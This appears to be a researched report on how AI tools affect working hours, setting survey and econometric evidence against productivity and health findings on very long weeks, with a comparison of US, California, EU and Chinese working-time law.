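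Taken at face value, the two totals leave a net saving of 4.6 hours a week, or about 55 minutes a day. But the true figure depends on what people meant by their answers. Botsitting made up 37% of the time they spent with AI, which implies about 17 hours of AI use a week. Another 27%, or roughly 4.7 hours, went on learning the tools and building agents. If those hours also count against the time saved, the saving disappears. If people had already subtracted all this time when they estimated 11 hours, the net saving is the full 11 hours.

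The 11 hours may not be a separate estimate, because workers told Glean that AI automates 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If Glean converted one figure into the other, it assumed that automating 27% of someone's output saves 27% of their time. Glean also has a commercial interest in the result, since it blames the lost time on AI tools that lack context about the company, and its product supplies that context. The survey also doesn't establish whether anyone went home earlier.

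The U.S. Census Bureau, which has no product to sell, asked workers about tasks, not working days. Its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about a third of workers who had used AI in the previous week finished tasks one to two hours faster. A quarter saved less than an hour, 15% saved three hours and another 15% saved four, according to CBS News. How much time this saves over a week depends on how often the task comes up. Someone who saves two hours on a monthly report gains only about half an hour a week.

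Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time US workers with computer-based jobs in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* reports that 46% of AI users said their employer expected them to handle more after they started using it, while 26% put the time they saved into extra tasks. If both figures are right, many people faced higher expectations without choosing to put the time they saved into more work, a less voluntary pattern than the one Ye saw.

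Some people do get free time. *Workers are using AI to sneak out for spin classes* (Royle, 2026) describes research by Zoom in which workers gained about 30 minutes a day and used some of it for errands or exercise. Zoom sells AI tools, so this figure needs the same caution as Glean's. Still, a midday gym class is leisure even if the person logs off at the usual time, and ActivTrak's span would not register it.

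### Danish records and American diaries

Economists have tried to get around both problems, faulty memory and the tendency of busy people to use AI more. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, RFBerlin, 2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours in Denmark. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with many tasks suited to AI, including software development and marketing, and the records ran to December 2024.

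They used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how hours changed for people who adopted chatbots with how they changed for similar people who did not. For example, if adopters went from 38 hours a week before ChatGPT to 38.5 after it, while non-adopters went from 36 to 36.5, both groups' hours grew by half an hour, so the estimated effect of AI would be zero. A simple comparison like ActivTrak's would show a two-hour gap, even though that gap existed before ChatGPT.

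Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the effect on recorded hours in Denmark was very close to zero. They could rule out a change of more than 2% in either direction, or about 45 minutes in the standard 37-hour week. Yet many of the workers said chatbots saved them time. When asked what they did with that time, 85% said they moved on to other tasks, and far fewer said they took more leisure.

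This study is the most convincing evidence that chatbots had not shortened the official working week by the end of 2024, but it is less useful for measuring unrecorded work. Salaried employees usually don't report answering a chatbot at 9 p.m. or finishing their work early, so employers' records could stay flat while real working time rose or fell. The study also ends before AI agents that can work alone for hours became common, and founders describe waking up to check on these agents.

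Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found that AI had a large effect in lengthening the working day, contrary to what AI's promoters predict. They used diaries from the American Time Use Survey, which include unpaid work at home and which Robinson and colleagues had used to check people's estimates of their hours. Because the diaries don't record whether someone uses AI, they ranked occupations by generative AI exposure, a score for how many of their tasks ChatGPT could help with, and compared 2023 with 2022.

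The work week grew by 3.75 hours more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. Leisure fell by almost the same amount. The extra 3.75 hours are more than 10% of the sample's average week of 35.2 hours, and at least five times the largest effect consistent with the Danish data.

The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. Suppose that in 2023 the share of people using ChatGPT at work was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. If only users worked longer, each would have had to add 12.5 hours a week (3.75 ÷ 0.3) to raise the average that much, within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. Non-users might have worked longer too, if faster colleagues raised everyone's targets, but that would have had to happen quickly. It seems more likely that something else also changed in those occupations between 2022 and 2023, such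 as the return to offices after the pandemic.

Jiang and colleagues also studied the whole period from 2004 to 2023, using a different exposure score, based on AI patents. The same step up the ranking went with 2.25 more hours of work a week. When they compared each occupation only with itself over time, the figure fell to 1.15 hours. So about half of the link seems to come from lasting differences between occupations, with those suited to AI already having longer hours. The remaining hour or so is more credible, though most of the AI in those two decades was nothing like a chatbot.

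Researchers suggest several reasons why hours might rise. AI makes an hour of work more valuable, which gives people more reason to work (the substitution effect). It also lets employers monitor staff more closely, and occupations more exposed to monitoring software saw larger increases in hours when work moved online in 2020. Hours also rose more where workers had few other employers to choose from or where companies faced tough competition, apparently because those workers got less of the gain from AI and so had less reason to take time off.

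Two details limit how far the study applies to AI labs. Jiang and colleagues left the technology sector out of their main analysis because they wanted to study people who use AI rather than people who invent it. They also found no increase in working hours in occupations that already averaged 45 hours or more a week. If that pattern holds at the labs, AI may do little to lengthen a 70-hour week, perhaps because workers have so little free time left.

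### Findings of more free time

In South Korea, AI users reported a small reduction in working time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 workers for the country's central bank in May and June 2025. The survey asked how AI had changed the time each task took and, separately, how much people now produced if their earlier output was 100. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the average fall was 1.4%.

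Half of the users saved roughly nothing, and a minority saved more than 20%. Most people's savings came mainly from one task, with the top task accounting for about 70% of a user's total. Less experienced workers saved more. A few people said AI slowed their work, which Suh and Oh put down to the time spent learning the tools, writing prompts and checking the results.

But "working time" here excludes breaks and idle time. Someone who finishes their tasks faster and then chats with a colleague has cut their working time in this sense, even though they leave at the same hour. Suh and Oh concluded that people took the gains mainly as leisure on the job, because the time people saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with the change in their output.

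That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data support. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, which is only a third of the hour and a half they saved. If people were guessing at both figures, random errors would hide any real link and produce a correlation near zero. The results by occupation are also hard to reconcile with the average saving of 3.8% for all users, because the largest saving Suh and Oh report for any group is about 2.8%, among professionals. The occupational figures may include people who don't use AI.

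Still, the Korean survey raises the possibility that employees can keep the time AI saves them if their boss can't tell that a report took two hours instead of four. This possibility is mostly missing from the debate. It works best in jobs with a fixed amount to do. It would be harder at an AI lab, where there is always another experiment to run and colleagues own shares in the company.

AI may also save time at home. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied records of web browsing on home devices. People who choose to use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers looked at each household's browsing from before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on the kinds of sites ChatGPT could help with or replace were more likely to adopt it. The researchers used this earlier exposure to predict adoption and then estimated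 how adoption changed browsing, a method called *instrumental variables*.

Households that adopted ChatGPT for this reason spent more time on leisure browsing, but their time on productive online tasks didn't change. Blank and colleagues infer that the chatbot made chores such as planning and research quicker, which left more time for fun. Their method assumes that the households' earlier habits affected their later leisure only through ChatGPT, which can't be fully tested. Households with different habits in 2022 might have changed their leisure browsing in different ways even without ChatGPT.

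The data also left out smartphones, and the researchers advise against drawing conclusions about free time as a whole, according to UCLA Anderson Review. An extra hour of videos on a laptop might replace an hour spent on a phone or walking. The study is relevant to working hours mainly because it shows that AI can give people more leisure without their employer doing anything. Someone who works 90 hours a week would gain little from this because they have few hours at home.

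### Why more code doesn't mean fewer hours

AI probably does a larger share of the work at AI labs than anywhere else, so if it shortened the working day, the effect might be expected to show up there. Wilmers and colleagues reported that by August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. If an agent's hour were worth only a tenth of a person's, those six hours would add 60% to the output of each employee's hour, and the company could produce the same output as before with 62.5% of the human hours. Someone working 70 hours a week could work about 44. Yet the reports of 90-hour sprints also came out in August 2026.

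A company can also measure AI's effect by the share of its code that AI writes, or by how many code changes each engineer completes. Both figures can rise steeply while hours stay the same or go up, mainly because writing code is only part of the job. Someone also has to check each change before it is added to the product, and AI speeds up writing much more than checking.

A hypothetical engineer completes ten changes a week. Each change takes three hours to write, and for each one the engineer spends an hour reviewing a colleague's change. Meetings and other work take ten hours, so the week is 10 × (3 + 1) + 10 = 50 hours. With AI, writing a change takes one hour, including the prompts. Reviewing one now takes an hour and a half, because the colleague who submitted it knows the code less well and can't explain every line. Writing one change and reviewing another therefore takes 2.5 hours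 instead of four.

| | Before AI | AI, same output | AI, same hours | AI, double output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes completed | 10 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Hours writing | 30 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Hours reviewing | 10 | 15 | 24 | 30 |
| Other hours | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Working week** | **50** | **35** | **50** | **60** |

AI saves time on each change, but it shortens the week only if the engineer completes fewer than 16 changes. At 20 changes, the engineer produces twice as much code but works 60 hours, ten more than before. Review takes up half of those 60 hours. If each review took three hours instead of one and a half, AI would save no time, because writing and reviewing a change would again take four hours.

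The example assumes that all changes are of similar size, but an engineer might split one large change into four small ones, which would quadruple the count without adding any code. AI may also speed up review by finding bugs before a person looks. That would let more changes fit into 50 hours, but it would not shorten the week by itself. OpenAI's proposed pilots correspond to the 35-hour column, while a lab racing to release its next model is more likely to choose one of the last two columns.

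Glean's figures suggest that the review burden is plausible, since its respondents spent about as long making AI usable as producing work with it. Workers were 40% more likely to say that AI wore them out for every extra 10% of their AI time they spent debugging. If the same is true of engineers, a 50-hour week with 24 hours of review could feel longer than a 50-hour week with ten.

### Cause and correlation

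The clearest way to show how AI affects working hours would be to give it to some workers at random and withhold it from others. None of these studies did that, though some came much closer than others.

| Study | How it measured time | Result | Basis for a claim about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Observation and interviews, no weekly totals | Wider jobs, fewer pauses, several tasks at once | Workers' own accounts of what changed |
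| ActivTrak, October 2026 | Workday span in computer logs | 48 to 90 minutes a day longer for AI users | None, correlation only |
| Glean | Workers' estimates | 11 hours saved, 6.4 spent on upkeep | Workers' own guesses |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Official records | No change, with effects above 2% ruled out | Users and non-users, before and after ChatGPT |
| Jiang and colleagues | Time diaries | 3.75 hours a week longer in more exposed occupations | Occupations, before and after ChatGPT |
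| Suh and Oh | Workers' estimates | 3.8% less active work | Workers' own guesses |
| Blank and colleagues | Browsing records at home | More leisure browsing | Households' browsing habits before ChatGPT |

Only the Danish, American and household studies have designs meant to isolate cause, and each relies on an assumption. Humlum and Vestergaard assume that people who adopted chatbots would otherwise have followed the same path as those who did not. Jiang and colleagues assume that nothing else affected the exposed occupations differently in 2023, which is harder to accept because they compare whole occupations in a turbulent year. The Danish null result therefore deserves more weight on official hours, but it doesn't show whether people do more unrecorded work in the evenings, as Ye's interviews and the American diaries both suggest.

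Workers in the Berkeley report filled the time they saved with more work, while those in the Korean report rested. Both findings may be right, because the workplaces differed. Ye studied a small technology company where people could always find more to do, while Suh and Oh surveyed a whole country, including clerks and service workers whose tasks for the day may run out. The saved time didn't obviously make the day end sooner in either case. Whether people worked or rested seems to have depended on how much work was waiting, and AI labs have plenty of work to fill the time.

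A lab could run the missing experiment itself. When it has a new agent ready for its own engineers, it could randomly choose which teams get it a month early, then compare their hours with those of the teams still waiting. The lab would need to hold both groups to the same deadlines. If it gave the teams with the agent more work because they were faster, the experiment would measure the combined effect of the agent and the extra work.

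## What do very long hours do to output, health and safety work?

People produce less per hour in very long work weeks, and past some point the extra hours may add nothing to output. In the best-known data, from British munitions factories, people produced about as much in a 70-hour week as in a 56-hour one. People who work 55 or more hours a week have more strokes and somewhat more heart disease, though the evidence is weaker for young, well-paid staff. Overwork could plausibly make AI less safe, but nobody seems to have measured this at an AI lab.

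### Output in the munitions factories

When the First World War began, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in factories that made war supplies. An official committee later reported that weeks of 70 to 90 hours were common for men, and that weeks of more than 90 were "not infrequent". The committee also sent investigators into the factories to find out how hours affected output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed the investigators' figures.

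The main data cover about 210 people, mostly women, who made parts for fuzes at a large factory in the Midlands in 1916. Investigators recorded average hours and output each week for four groups, which gives 122 observations, with average hours ranging from 24 to 72.5 a week. The hours came from factory records and left out meals and interruptions. Most workers were paid by the piece, so the factory had to count what they made.

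Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. At 70 hours it was close to its level at 56 (popular versions often say 55). Pencavel's coefficients imply that a week of *H* hours, where *H* is above 49, yields as much as this many hours at the normal pace:

49 + (*H* − 49) − 0.036 × (*H* − 49)²

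A 60-hour week, for example, yields 49 + 11 − 4.4 = 55.6 hours' worth of work.

| Hours worked | Output, in hours at the normal pace | Average output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49.0 | 100% |
| 56 | 54.2 | 97% |
| 63 | 55.9 | 89% |
| 70 | 54.1 | 77% |
| 72 (a 996 week) | 53.0 | 74% |

At 90 hours, the formula implausibly predicts about 30 hours' worth of work, less than someone would get done in a 35-hour week. None of the observations went above 72.5 hours, and few were past the point where output peaked, so Pencavel concluded more cautiously that output isn't very sensitive to hours once they exceed 60.

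Part of the flattening comes from losing the day of rest. Longer weeks tended to include Sunday work, and Pencavel found that working on Sunday cut output by about 10% for the same weekly hours. When the regression includes Sunday work, output peaks at 68 hours a week instead of 63. From those coefficients, I calculate that, compared with 56 hours over six days, 70 hours would yield about 8% more output if worked over six days but about 4% less if worked over seven.

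Pencavel also writes that a six-day week of 48 hours produced 1.4% more than a seven-day week of 70. That figure appears to be a mistake, because it matches a calculation that takes the penalty for working Sundays from one regression and the effect of hours from another, which ignored Sundays. Using a single regression for both, the 70-hour week produces about 11% more, which is still a small gain for 46% more hours. For AI labs, the Sunday penalty suggests that a sprint with no days off may waste more effort than a 996 schedule, which leaves one day free.

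The point at which returns fall also depends on the job. Pencavel examined a second set of records, for 43 women who cut the ends off heavy shell forgings for 25 to 63 hours a week, and found that their output stayed roughly proportional to hours across that range. But most of them worked less than 49 hours, so this was a weak test of very long weeks. The data may also understate fatigue, because people made ill by long hours were absent and so missing from the figures.

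Some accounts claim more than Pencavel found. *When Human Fatigue Becomes AI’s Weakest Link* (2025), a post from the think tank AEI, cites the study as showing that working more than 55 to 60 hours a week reduces output because of the time needed to fix mistakes. Pencavel estimated that output peaks at somewhat longer hours, and the factory data did not measure time spent fixing mistakes.

### From shells to software

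No comparable study seems to have tracked programmers or AI researchers over such a wide range of hours, and one would be difficult to run partly because research output is harder to count than a factory's fuze parts. An engineer's week is also more varied than a factory worker's, and ten hours watching a training run are probably less tiring than ten hours at a lathe, so output might hold up for longer.

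But mistakes could make it fall sooner. Suppose a rested engineer writes code for an hour, with a 4% chance of adding a bug that takes ten hours to find and fix. The expected repair time is 24 minutes, which leaves a net gain of 36 minutes. If tiredness doubles the chance to 8%, the net gain falls to 12 minutes, although the engineer writes as much code as before. A manager who counts code changes would not notice the difference until later, and a colleague might spend the ten hours fixing the bug.

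Some evidence comes from hospital nursing, which depends on attention and judgement. Pencavel cites a study in which nurses were significantly more likely to make errors when they worked shifts of more than 12 hours or weeks of more than 40. This supports the idea that tired professionals make more mistakes, but programmers can usually stop and run a test before acting, while nurses on a ward often can't.

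In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) returned to the munitions workers and argued that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one, so later work suffers. OpenAI's Codex sprint lasted seven weeks. On the factory curve, seven weeks at 63 hours would produce as much as eight weeks at 49. The team would gain one week, but could lose it if everyone worked slowly afterwards. A lab might still accept that trade if launching a week earlier mattered more than its total output for the year.

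The same curve weakens the financial case for long weeks. For the engineer who costs $1.2 million a year, going from 40 to 56 hours a week cuts what the employer pays for each hour's worth of work from $625 to about $460. At 70 hours the figure is still about $460, so the employer gains nothing from the extra 14 hours.

If that holds for software, it is odd that companies ask for 70 or 80 hours. Pencavel quotes the economist John Hicks, who thought it had probably "never entered the heads of most employers" that they could shorten hours and maintain output. A lab would find lost output much harder to notice than employers in 1916, who could count the shells their workers made.

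### Stroke and heart disease

The most widely cited health figures come from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO). *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021) attributed 745,194 deaths in 2016 to working 55 hours or more a week. Of these, 398,441 were from stroke and 346,753 from ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood.

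1. Reviewers pooled earlier studies that compared people working at least 55 hours a week with people working 35 to 40. The long-hours group had a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease.
2. The researchers used 2,324 surveys from 154 countries to estimate how many people had worked such hours. They assumed that the diseases take about ten years to develop, so deaths in 2016 depended on hours worked between 2001 and 2010.
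3. They combined the two to get the share of deaths due to long hours, *P*(*RR* − 1) ÷ [1 + *P*(*RR* − 1)], where *P* is the share of people who worked them and *RR* is the relative risk. If 20% of a group had worked such weeks, the share for stroke would be 0.07 ÷ 1.07, or 6.5%.

PAHO's *Long working hours increasing deaths from heart disease and stroke* (2021), the official announcement, said that long hours "led to" the deaths. Pega and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they acknowledge that they can't be certain the link is causal, because people who work long hours may differ from others in ways the studies missed. The evidence on fatal strokes was also too weak to use, so they applied the figure for non-fatal strokes to fatal ones.

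Another assumption probably matters more for people who spend only a few years at an AI lab. The researchers classed people by their longest working hours in any year of the ten-year window, so someone who worked 55 hours a week for one year and 40 for the other nine counted as a long-hours worker. When they used each person's most common hours instead, the estimated number of deaths fell substantially. The estimates therefore can't show how much harm two intense years would do. They also don't distinguish a 90-hour week from a 60-hour one, because both fall into the same group.

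Researchers also disagree about whether the heart risk applies to well-paid staff. Rugulies, who co-wrote the WHO/ILO estimates, reviews the dispute in *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (2024) and presents the critics' case fairly. Kivimäki and colleagues argued that the risk may be limited to workers of low socioeconomic position, perhaps because of what their jobs involve. Consistent with this, a large Danish study found that working more than 48 hours a week was associated with a 27% increase in heart disease among people in low positions and no increase among those in high ones. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

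The debate about stroke is more about which type is linked to long hours. The Danish researchers found no overall increase, but they did find more haemorrhagic strokes, which involve bleeding, and a French study found the same.

Age makes a large difference too. Most of the deaths in the WHO/ILO estimates were at ages 60 to 79, according to the announcement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Southeast Asia & Pacific*. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 100,000 people in their early thirties have a stroke each year. A 35% increase would raise that to 13.5, or about one extra stroke per decade in a lab where 3,000 people of that age worked such hours. The drive home is probably a greater concern for a young engineer. Pencavel cites research in which medical interns, who are also young and highly educated, were significantly more likely to crash their cars after extended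 shifts.

None of this covers more ordinary harms, such as poor sleep. Amin Shali reported sleeping better after leaving Google. Such harms may be the most common ones at AI labs, but the evidence for them there comes only from individual accounts.

### Workload and fear at AI organisations

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported on mental strain among people who build and test AI. According to ETNews' *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* (2026), a South Korean account of the report, several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models, so the labs' release schedules affect its staff too.

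Four people familiar with the matter cited as reasons the intense testing before each new model comes out and the experience of watching the technology spread and improve faster than expected. Shorter hours or more staff would help with the testing workload but would do little for someone who is frightened by what the tests reveal. "Several" is a vague number, and the report is not evidence that AISI's staff work 90-hour weeks.

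Some departures have much more to do with fear than with hours. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He said neither company was acting responsibly, so attributing his resignation to overwork would misrepresent it.

Trying to keep up with the constant pace of new models can also cause a milder strain, an exhaustion that an essay in Communications of the ACM calls "AI fatigue". Someone could feel this in a 40-hour week. Interconnects' *Burning out* quotes a writer who said that, among Apple's engineers in China, the deaths mattered more than the divorces. It adds that the same is "surely playing out in AI", but this is a guess that studies of AI workers have not so far confirmed.

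Lilian Weng's departure from Thinking Machines Lab is more clearly about workload. In a July 2026 note to colleagues, she wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her beyond what her health could sustain, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She felt guilty when she tried to rest while the company was rushing to release Inkling, its first open-weight model (one that others can download and run). Weng did not name a diagnosis, and her note is evidence of how she experienced the job, not of what caused any illness.

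Within days, Weng was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to build better AI. The Next Web called this ironic, since that is a busy area of the field. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Weng had attributed the toll to being a co-founder and had said she wanted a more focused position. A demanding research job may still be easier than running a startup. Her hours at OpenAI are not public.

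The Next Web describes a pattern that includes Weng, Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang of xAI, who all stepped back for health reasons. Simo had a chronic illness and Yang had Lyme disease. Their cases show that these jobs are hard to do while ill, but not that the jobs made them ill.

### Does overwork make AI less safe?

The argument that long hours harm safety work starts with people testing models under time pressure and working long hours to finish. Tired people make more mistakes, some of which could lead them to miss a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard. If no later check catches the mistake, the company releases a model that it should have held back.

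The evidence for the first step is fairly good. ETNews describes intense testing ahead of releases, and a researcher who chose AISI over a lab wrote that "all aspects of safety are understaffed". Exact testing times are harder to pin down. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. Six days would be very short for a full evaluation, but the institute may have had access before the announcement. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that AISI got no access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, before its release. Better-rested testers could not have fixed that lack of access.

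When staff take leave because they fear the technology, those who remain can end up with more work. If two people in a team of ten are away and the work stays the same, the other eight go from 40 hours a week to 50.

The evidence for the second step, that tired people make more mistakes, comes from studies of other jobs, such as the one of nurses. AI testers probably make more mistakes when tired too, but nobody seems to have published their error rates by hours worked.

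The third step, from mistakes to danger, has the least support. AEI argues that tired developers leave behind "technical debt", meaning flaws in code and design that take more work to fix later, and that these flaws could multiply as AI systems help to build their successors. The post itself says that errors could spread between linked systems "at least theoretically". There seems to be no public case of investigators tracing a dangerous release or a missed warning to an exhausted employee.

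The main reply is that labs have safeguards that don't depend on one tired person. Automated tests run the same way at any hour, and a staged release limits the damage if the tests miss something. Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release in April because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws. Holding a model back this way gives testers more time and keeps the number of users small.

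How much these layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If three independent checks each miss one flaw in ten, one flaw in 1,000 gets past all of them. If tiredness doubles the miss rate of one human check, two in 1,000 get through. If all three checks depend on tired people and tiredness doubles the miss rate of each, eight in 1,000 do. If all three rely on the same badly written test, they miss the same flaws, and one in ten gets through.

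Automation therefore moves some of the risk to the people who write the tests, choose the pass marks and decide what to do about odd results. It is also unfinished. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. He was not writing about tired staff, but if automated checks are not good enough yet, human judgement still matters a great deal.

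Long hours can make a release safer when the date is fixed. Suppose ten testers have two weeks to do 1,200 hours of work. At 40 hours a week, they finish 800 hours, or two-thirds of the tests. At 60 hours, even with the slowdown seen in the munitions factories, they finish the equivalent of 1,112 hours, or 93%. Unless tiredness ruins many of those tests, the lab will know more about its model than it would have with 40-hour weeks. A limit on testers' hours would reduce the risk only if the lab also hired more testers or postponed the release.

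## Is a 90-hour week legal, and what has shortened working hours?

In the United States, a 90-hour week is legal for almost any adult, and employers usually don't have to pay salaried engineers extra for it. In the EU, Britain and China, the same week would, for most employees, break the rules on working time or rest, though enforcement is often weak. Working hours have fallen far since the nineteenth century as people grew richer, with help from unions and laws. Recent trials of a four-day week had good results, but mostly at organisations that had volunteered to try one.

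### US federal law

The main federal law on working time, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, doesn't limit weekly hours for anyone aged 16 or over, according to the US Department of Labor's *Overtime Pay*. But employers must pay at least one and a half times the normal rate for each hour above 40 in a week, and they can't average a long week with a shorter one. At $60 an hour, a 90-hour week would cost 40 × $60 + 50 × $90 = $6,900.

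Most engineers at AI labs would get none of that extra pay, because they are probably exempt employees, meaning salaried workers to whom the overtime rules do not apply. The US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #17E* (2024) gives the tests for computer staff:

1. The employee is a systems analyst, programmer, software engineer or similarly skilled worker.
2. Their main duty is systems analysis, or designing, developing, testing or modifying computer systems or programs.
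3. They earn a salary of at least $684 a week ($35,568 a year), or at least $27.63 an hour.

The exemption doesn't cover people who make or repair hardware, or those who only use software to do another job. But the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #17A* (2019) describes other exemptions that would cover many of their colleagues. A research scientist could qualify as a professional, whose work requires advanced knowledge from long specialised study. A manager could qualify as an executive by directing at least two full-time employees and having a real say in hiring and firing. Office staff who earn at least $107,432 a year qualify if they regularly perform just one of the listed exempt duties, and most office staff at an AI lab would probably pass this test.

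Someone who earned the salary floor of $684 a week and worked 90 hours would make $7.60 an hour, barely above the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The Biden administration tried to raise the floor to $1,128 a week, but federal courts in Texas struck down the rule, and the Department of Labor formally rescinded it in May 2026, according to the National Law Review. The higher floor would have made little difference at AI labs, where engineers earn several times as much.

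An engineer who refuses to work a 90-hour week has little protection either. Employment in most of the country is "at will", which means an employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason.

### California's stricter tests

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have their headquarters, doesn't cap weekly hours for adults in ordinary jobs, but its overtime rules are stricter than federal ones. Non-exempt employees get overtime pay after eight hours in a day as well as after 40 in a week. They get double pay after 12 hours in a day, or after eight on a seventh consecutive day in the workweek, according to SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff.

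California also makes it harder to classify someone as exempt. Morgan Lewis' *California Announces 2026 Increase in Computer Professional Exemption Compensation Rate* (2025) gives the current pay thresholds for computer staff, which the state adjusts each year for inflation. Mondaq's *New California 2026 Minimum Wage Will Also Increase Salary Threshold* gives the lower threshold for executives, administrators and other professionals.

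| | Federal law | California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum salary for most exempt staff | $35,568 | $70,304 |
| Minimum salary for exempt computer staff | $35,568 | $122,573.13 |
| Minimum hourly pay for exempt computer staff | $27.63 | $58.85 |
| Easier test for highly paid office staff | From $107,432 a year | None |
| Overtime begins after | 40 hours a week | 8 hours a day or 40 a week |

The minimum salary for most exempt staff in California will rise to $72,384 in January 2027, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California’s minimum wage set to increase to $17.40 per hour* (2026). The state calculates it as twice the minimum wage for a 40-hour week. An exempt employee on exactly that salary who works more than 80 hours a week can therefore legally earn less per hour than the minimum wage.

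AI lab staff usually earn enough to meet the pay threshold for exemption, so the duties test matters more. According to Work Lawyers' *The Computer Professional Exemption to California’s Wage and Hour Laws*, exempt computer staff must spend more than half their working time on intellectual or creative work that requires discretion and independent judgement. Trainees, entry-level staff and people who still need close supervision don't qualify, however much they earn. In a dispute, the employer has to prove that the employee is exempt.

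Some people at AI companies might therefore have a claim. Suppose an engineer whom Meta drafted into an AI team spends most of the week labelling data. Labelling is not obviously software engineering, and some of it may need little independent judgement. A court would look at what the engineer does rather than the job title, and could still decide that the work falls under a different exemption.

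AI may also change who is exempt from overtime. Law360's *Employment Authority* suggested that employers may owe more overtime as AI makes the definitions of exempt work less clear. If an agent makes all the design decisions and a junior programmer only passes on its output, the programmer's job may no longer involve enough judgement to be exempt. That argument would be much harder to make for a senior engineer who decides what the agent should build and whether its code is safe to use.

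California also entitles non-exempt staff, but not exempt engineers, to one day of rest a week. *California Supreme Court Clarifies Day of Rest Rules*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that employees may choose to work the seventh day as long as the employer has told them of their right to rest and doesn't encourage them to give it up. The count of days restarts each workweek, so someone who rests on the first day of one week and the last day of the next can work 12 days in a row.

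### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Working Time Directive limits the average work week to 48 hours, including overtime, and requires 11 hours of rest a day plus a further 24 hours of uninterrupted rest every seven days, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. Countries can let employers average the 48 hours over up to four months, so a single week above 48 isn't necessarily illegal.

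The rest rules are the main obstacle to a 90-hour week. Someone who works six days needs five rest periods of at least 11 hours between working days and one of at least 35 hours, for a total of at least 90 hours. That leaves at most 78 of the week's 168 hours for work and breaks. Countries can also let employers calculate weekly rest over 14 days, which could move the day off into the following week. Seven 13-hour days, or 91 hours, would then be possible, but 90 hours of work would leave less than nine minutes a day for breaks.

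National governments can exempt managing executives and other senior decision-makers from parts of these rules. The head of a research division might qualify, but an engineer working to someone else's launch date probably wouldn't, even on a very high salary. Under US law, by contrast, high pay makes it easier to classify someone as exempt.

The directive also lets countries allow individual workers to opt out of the 48-hour limit, according to Eurofound. Britain used this opt-out widely as an EU member and kept it after leaving. Workers there can opt out in writing, employers may not punish them for refusing, and workers can cancel the opt-out by giving notice, usually seven days.

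But workers in Britain who opt out of the 48-hour average are still entitled to rest periods. This matters for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The schedule French-Owen described for OpenAI's Codex sprint, with people leaving at 11 or midnight and returning at 7, would normally break Britain's daily rest rule even if everyone had opted out. The rule has exceptions, such as emergencies and some surges in activity, but employers must generally give the missed rest later.

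Enforcement relies heavily on employees complaining, and people who fear a bad review may not complain. EU employers have to keep better records, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that they need a system for measuring each worker's daily hours. A lab with an office in Dublin or Paris should therefore have records of the hours its staff there work, while nobody has published such data for its Californian staff.

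### China and 996

On paper, China's limits are stricter still. The standard week is 40 hours, and the Labour Law, in force since 1995, limits overtime to three hours a day and 36 hours a month. A single 996 week, counted as 72 hours, uses 32 of the month's 36 overtime hours.

In August 2021, China's Supreme People's Court and its labour ministry published ten model overtime disputes to guide courts and arbitrators. In one, a courier company had fired a worker named Zhang for refusing a 996 schedule. The arbitrators awarded Zhang 8,000 yuan (roughly $1,200), and the court and ministry described the schedule as a serious breach of the legal limit. 996 was already illegal for staff on standard hours, so the guidance did not create a new ban.

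Enforcement has been much weaker than the law. Workers usually have to bring a case themselves and prove that they worked the overtime, which is risky if they want to keep the job. Inspectors can fine a company only 100 to 500 yuan per affected worker for excessive overtime. Long weeks were evidently still common two years after the guidance. China's official statistics put the average week for company employees at about 49 hours in 2023, while the limit of 36 overtime hours a month allows an average of about 48.

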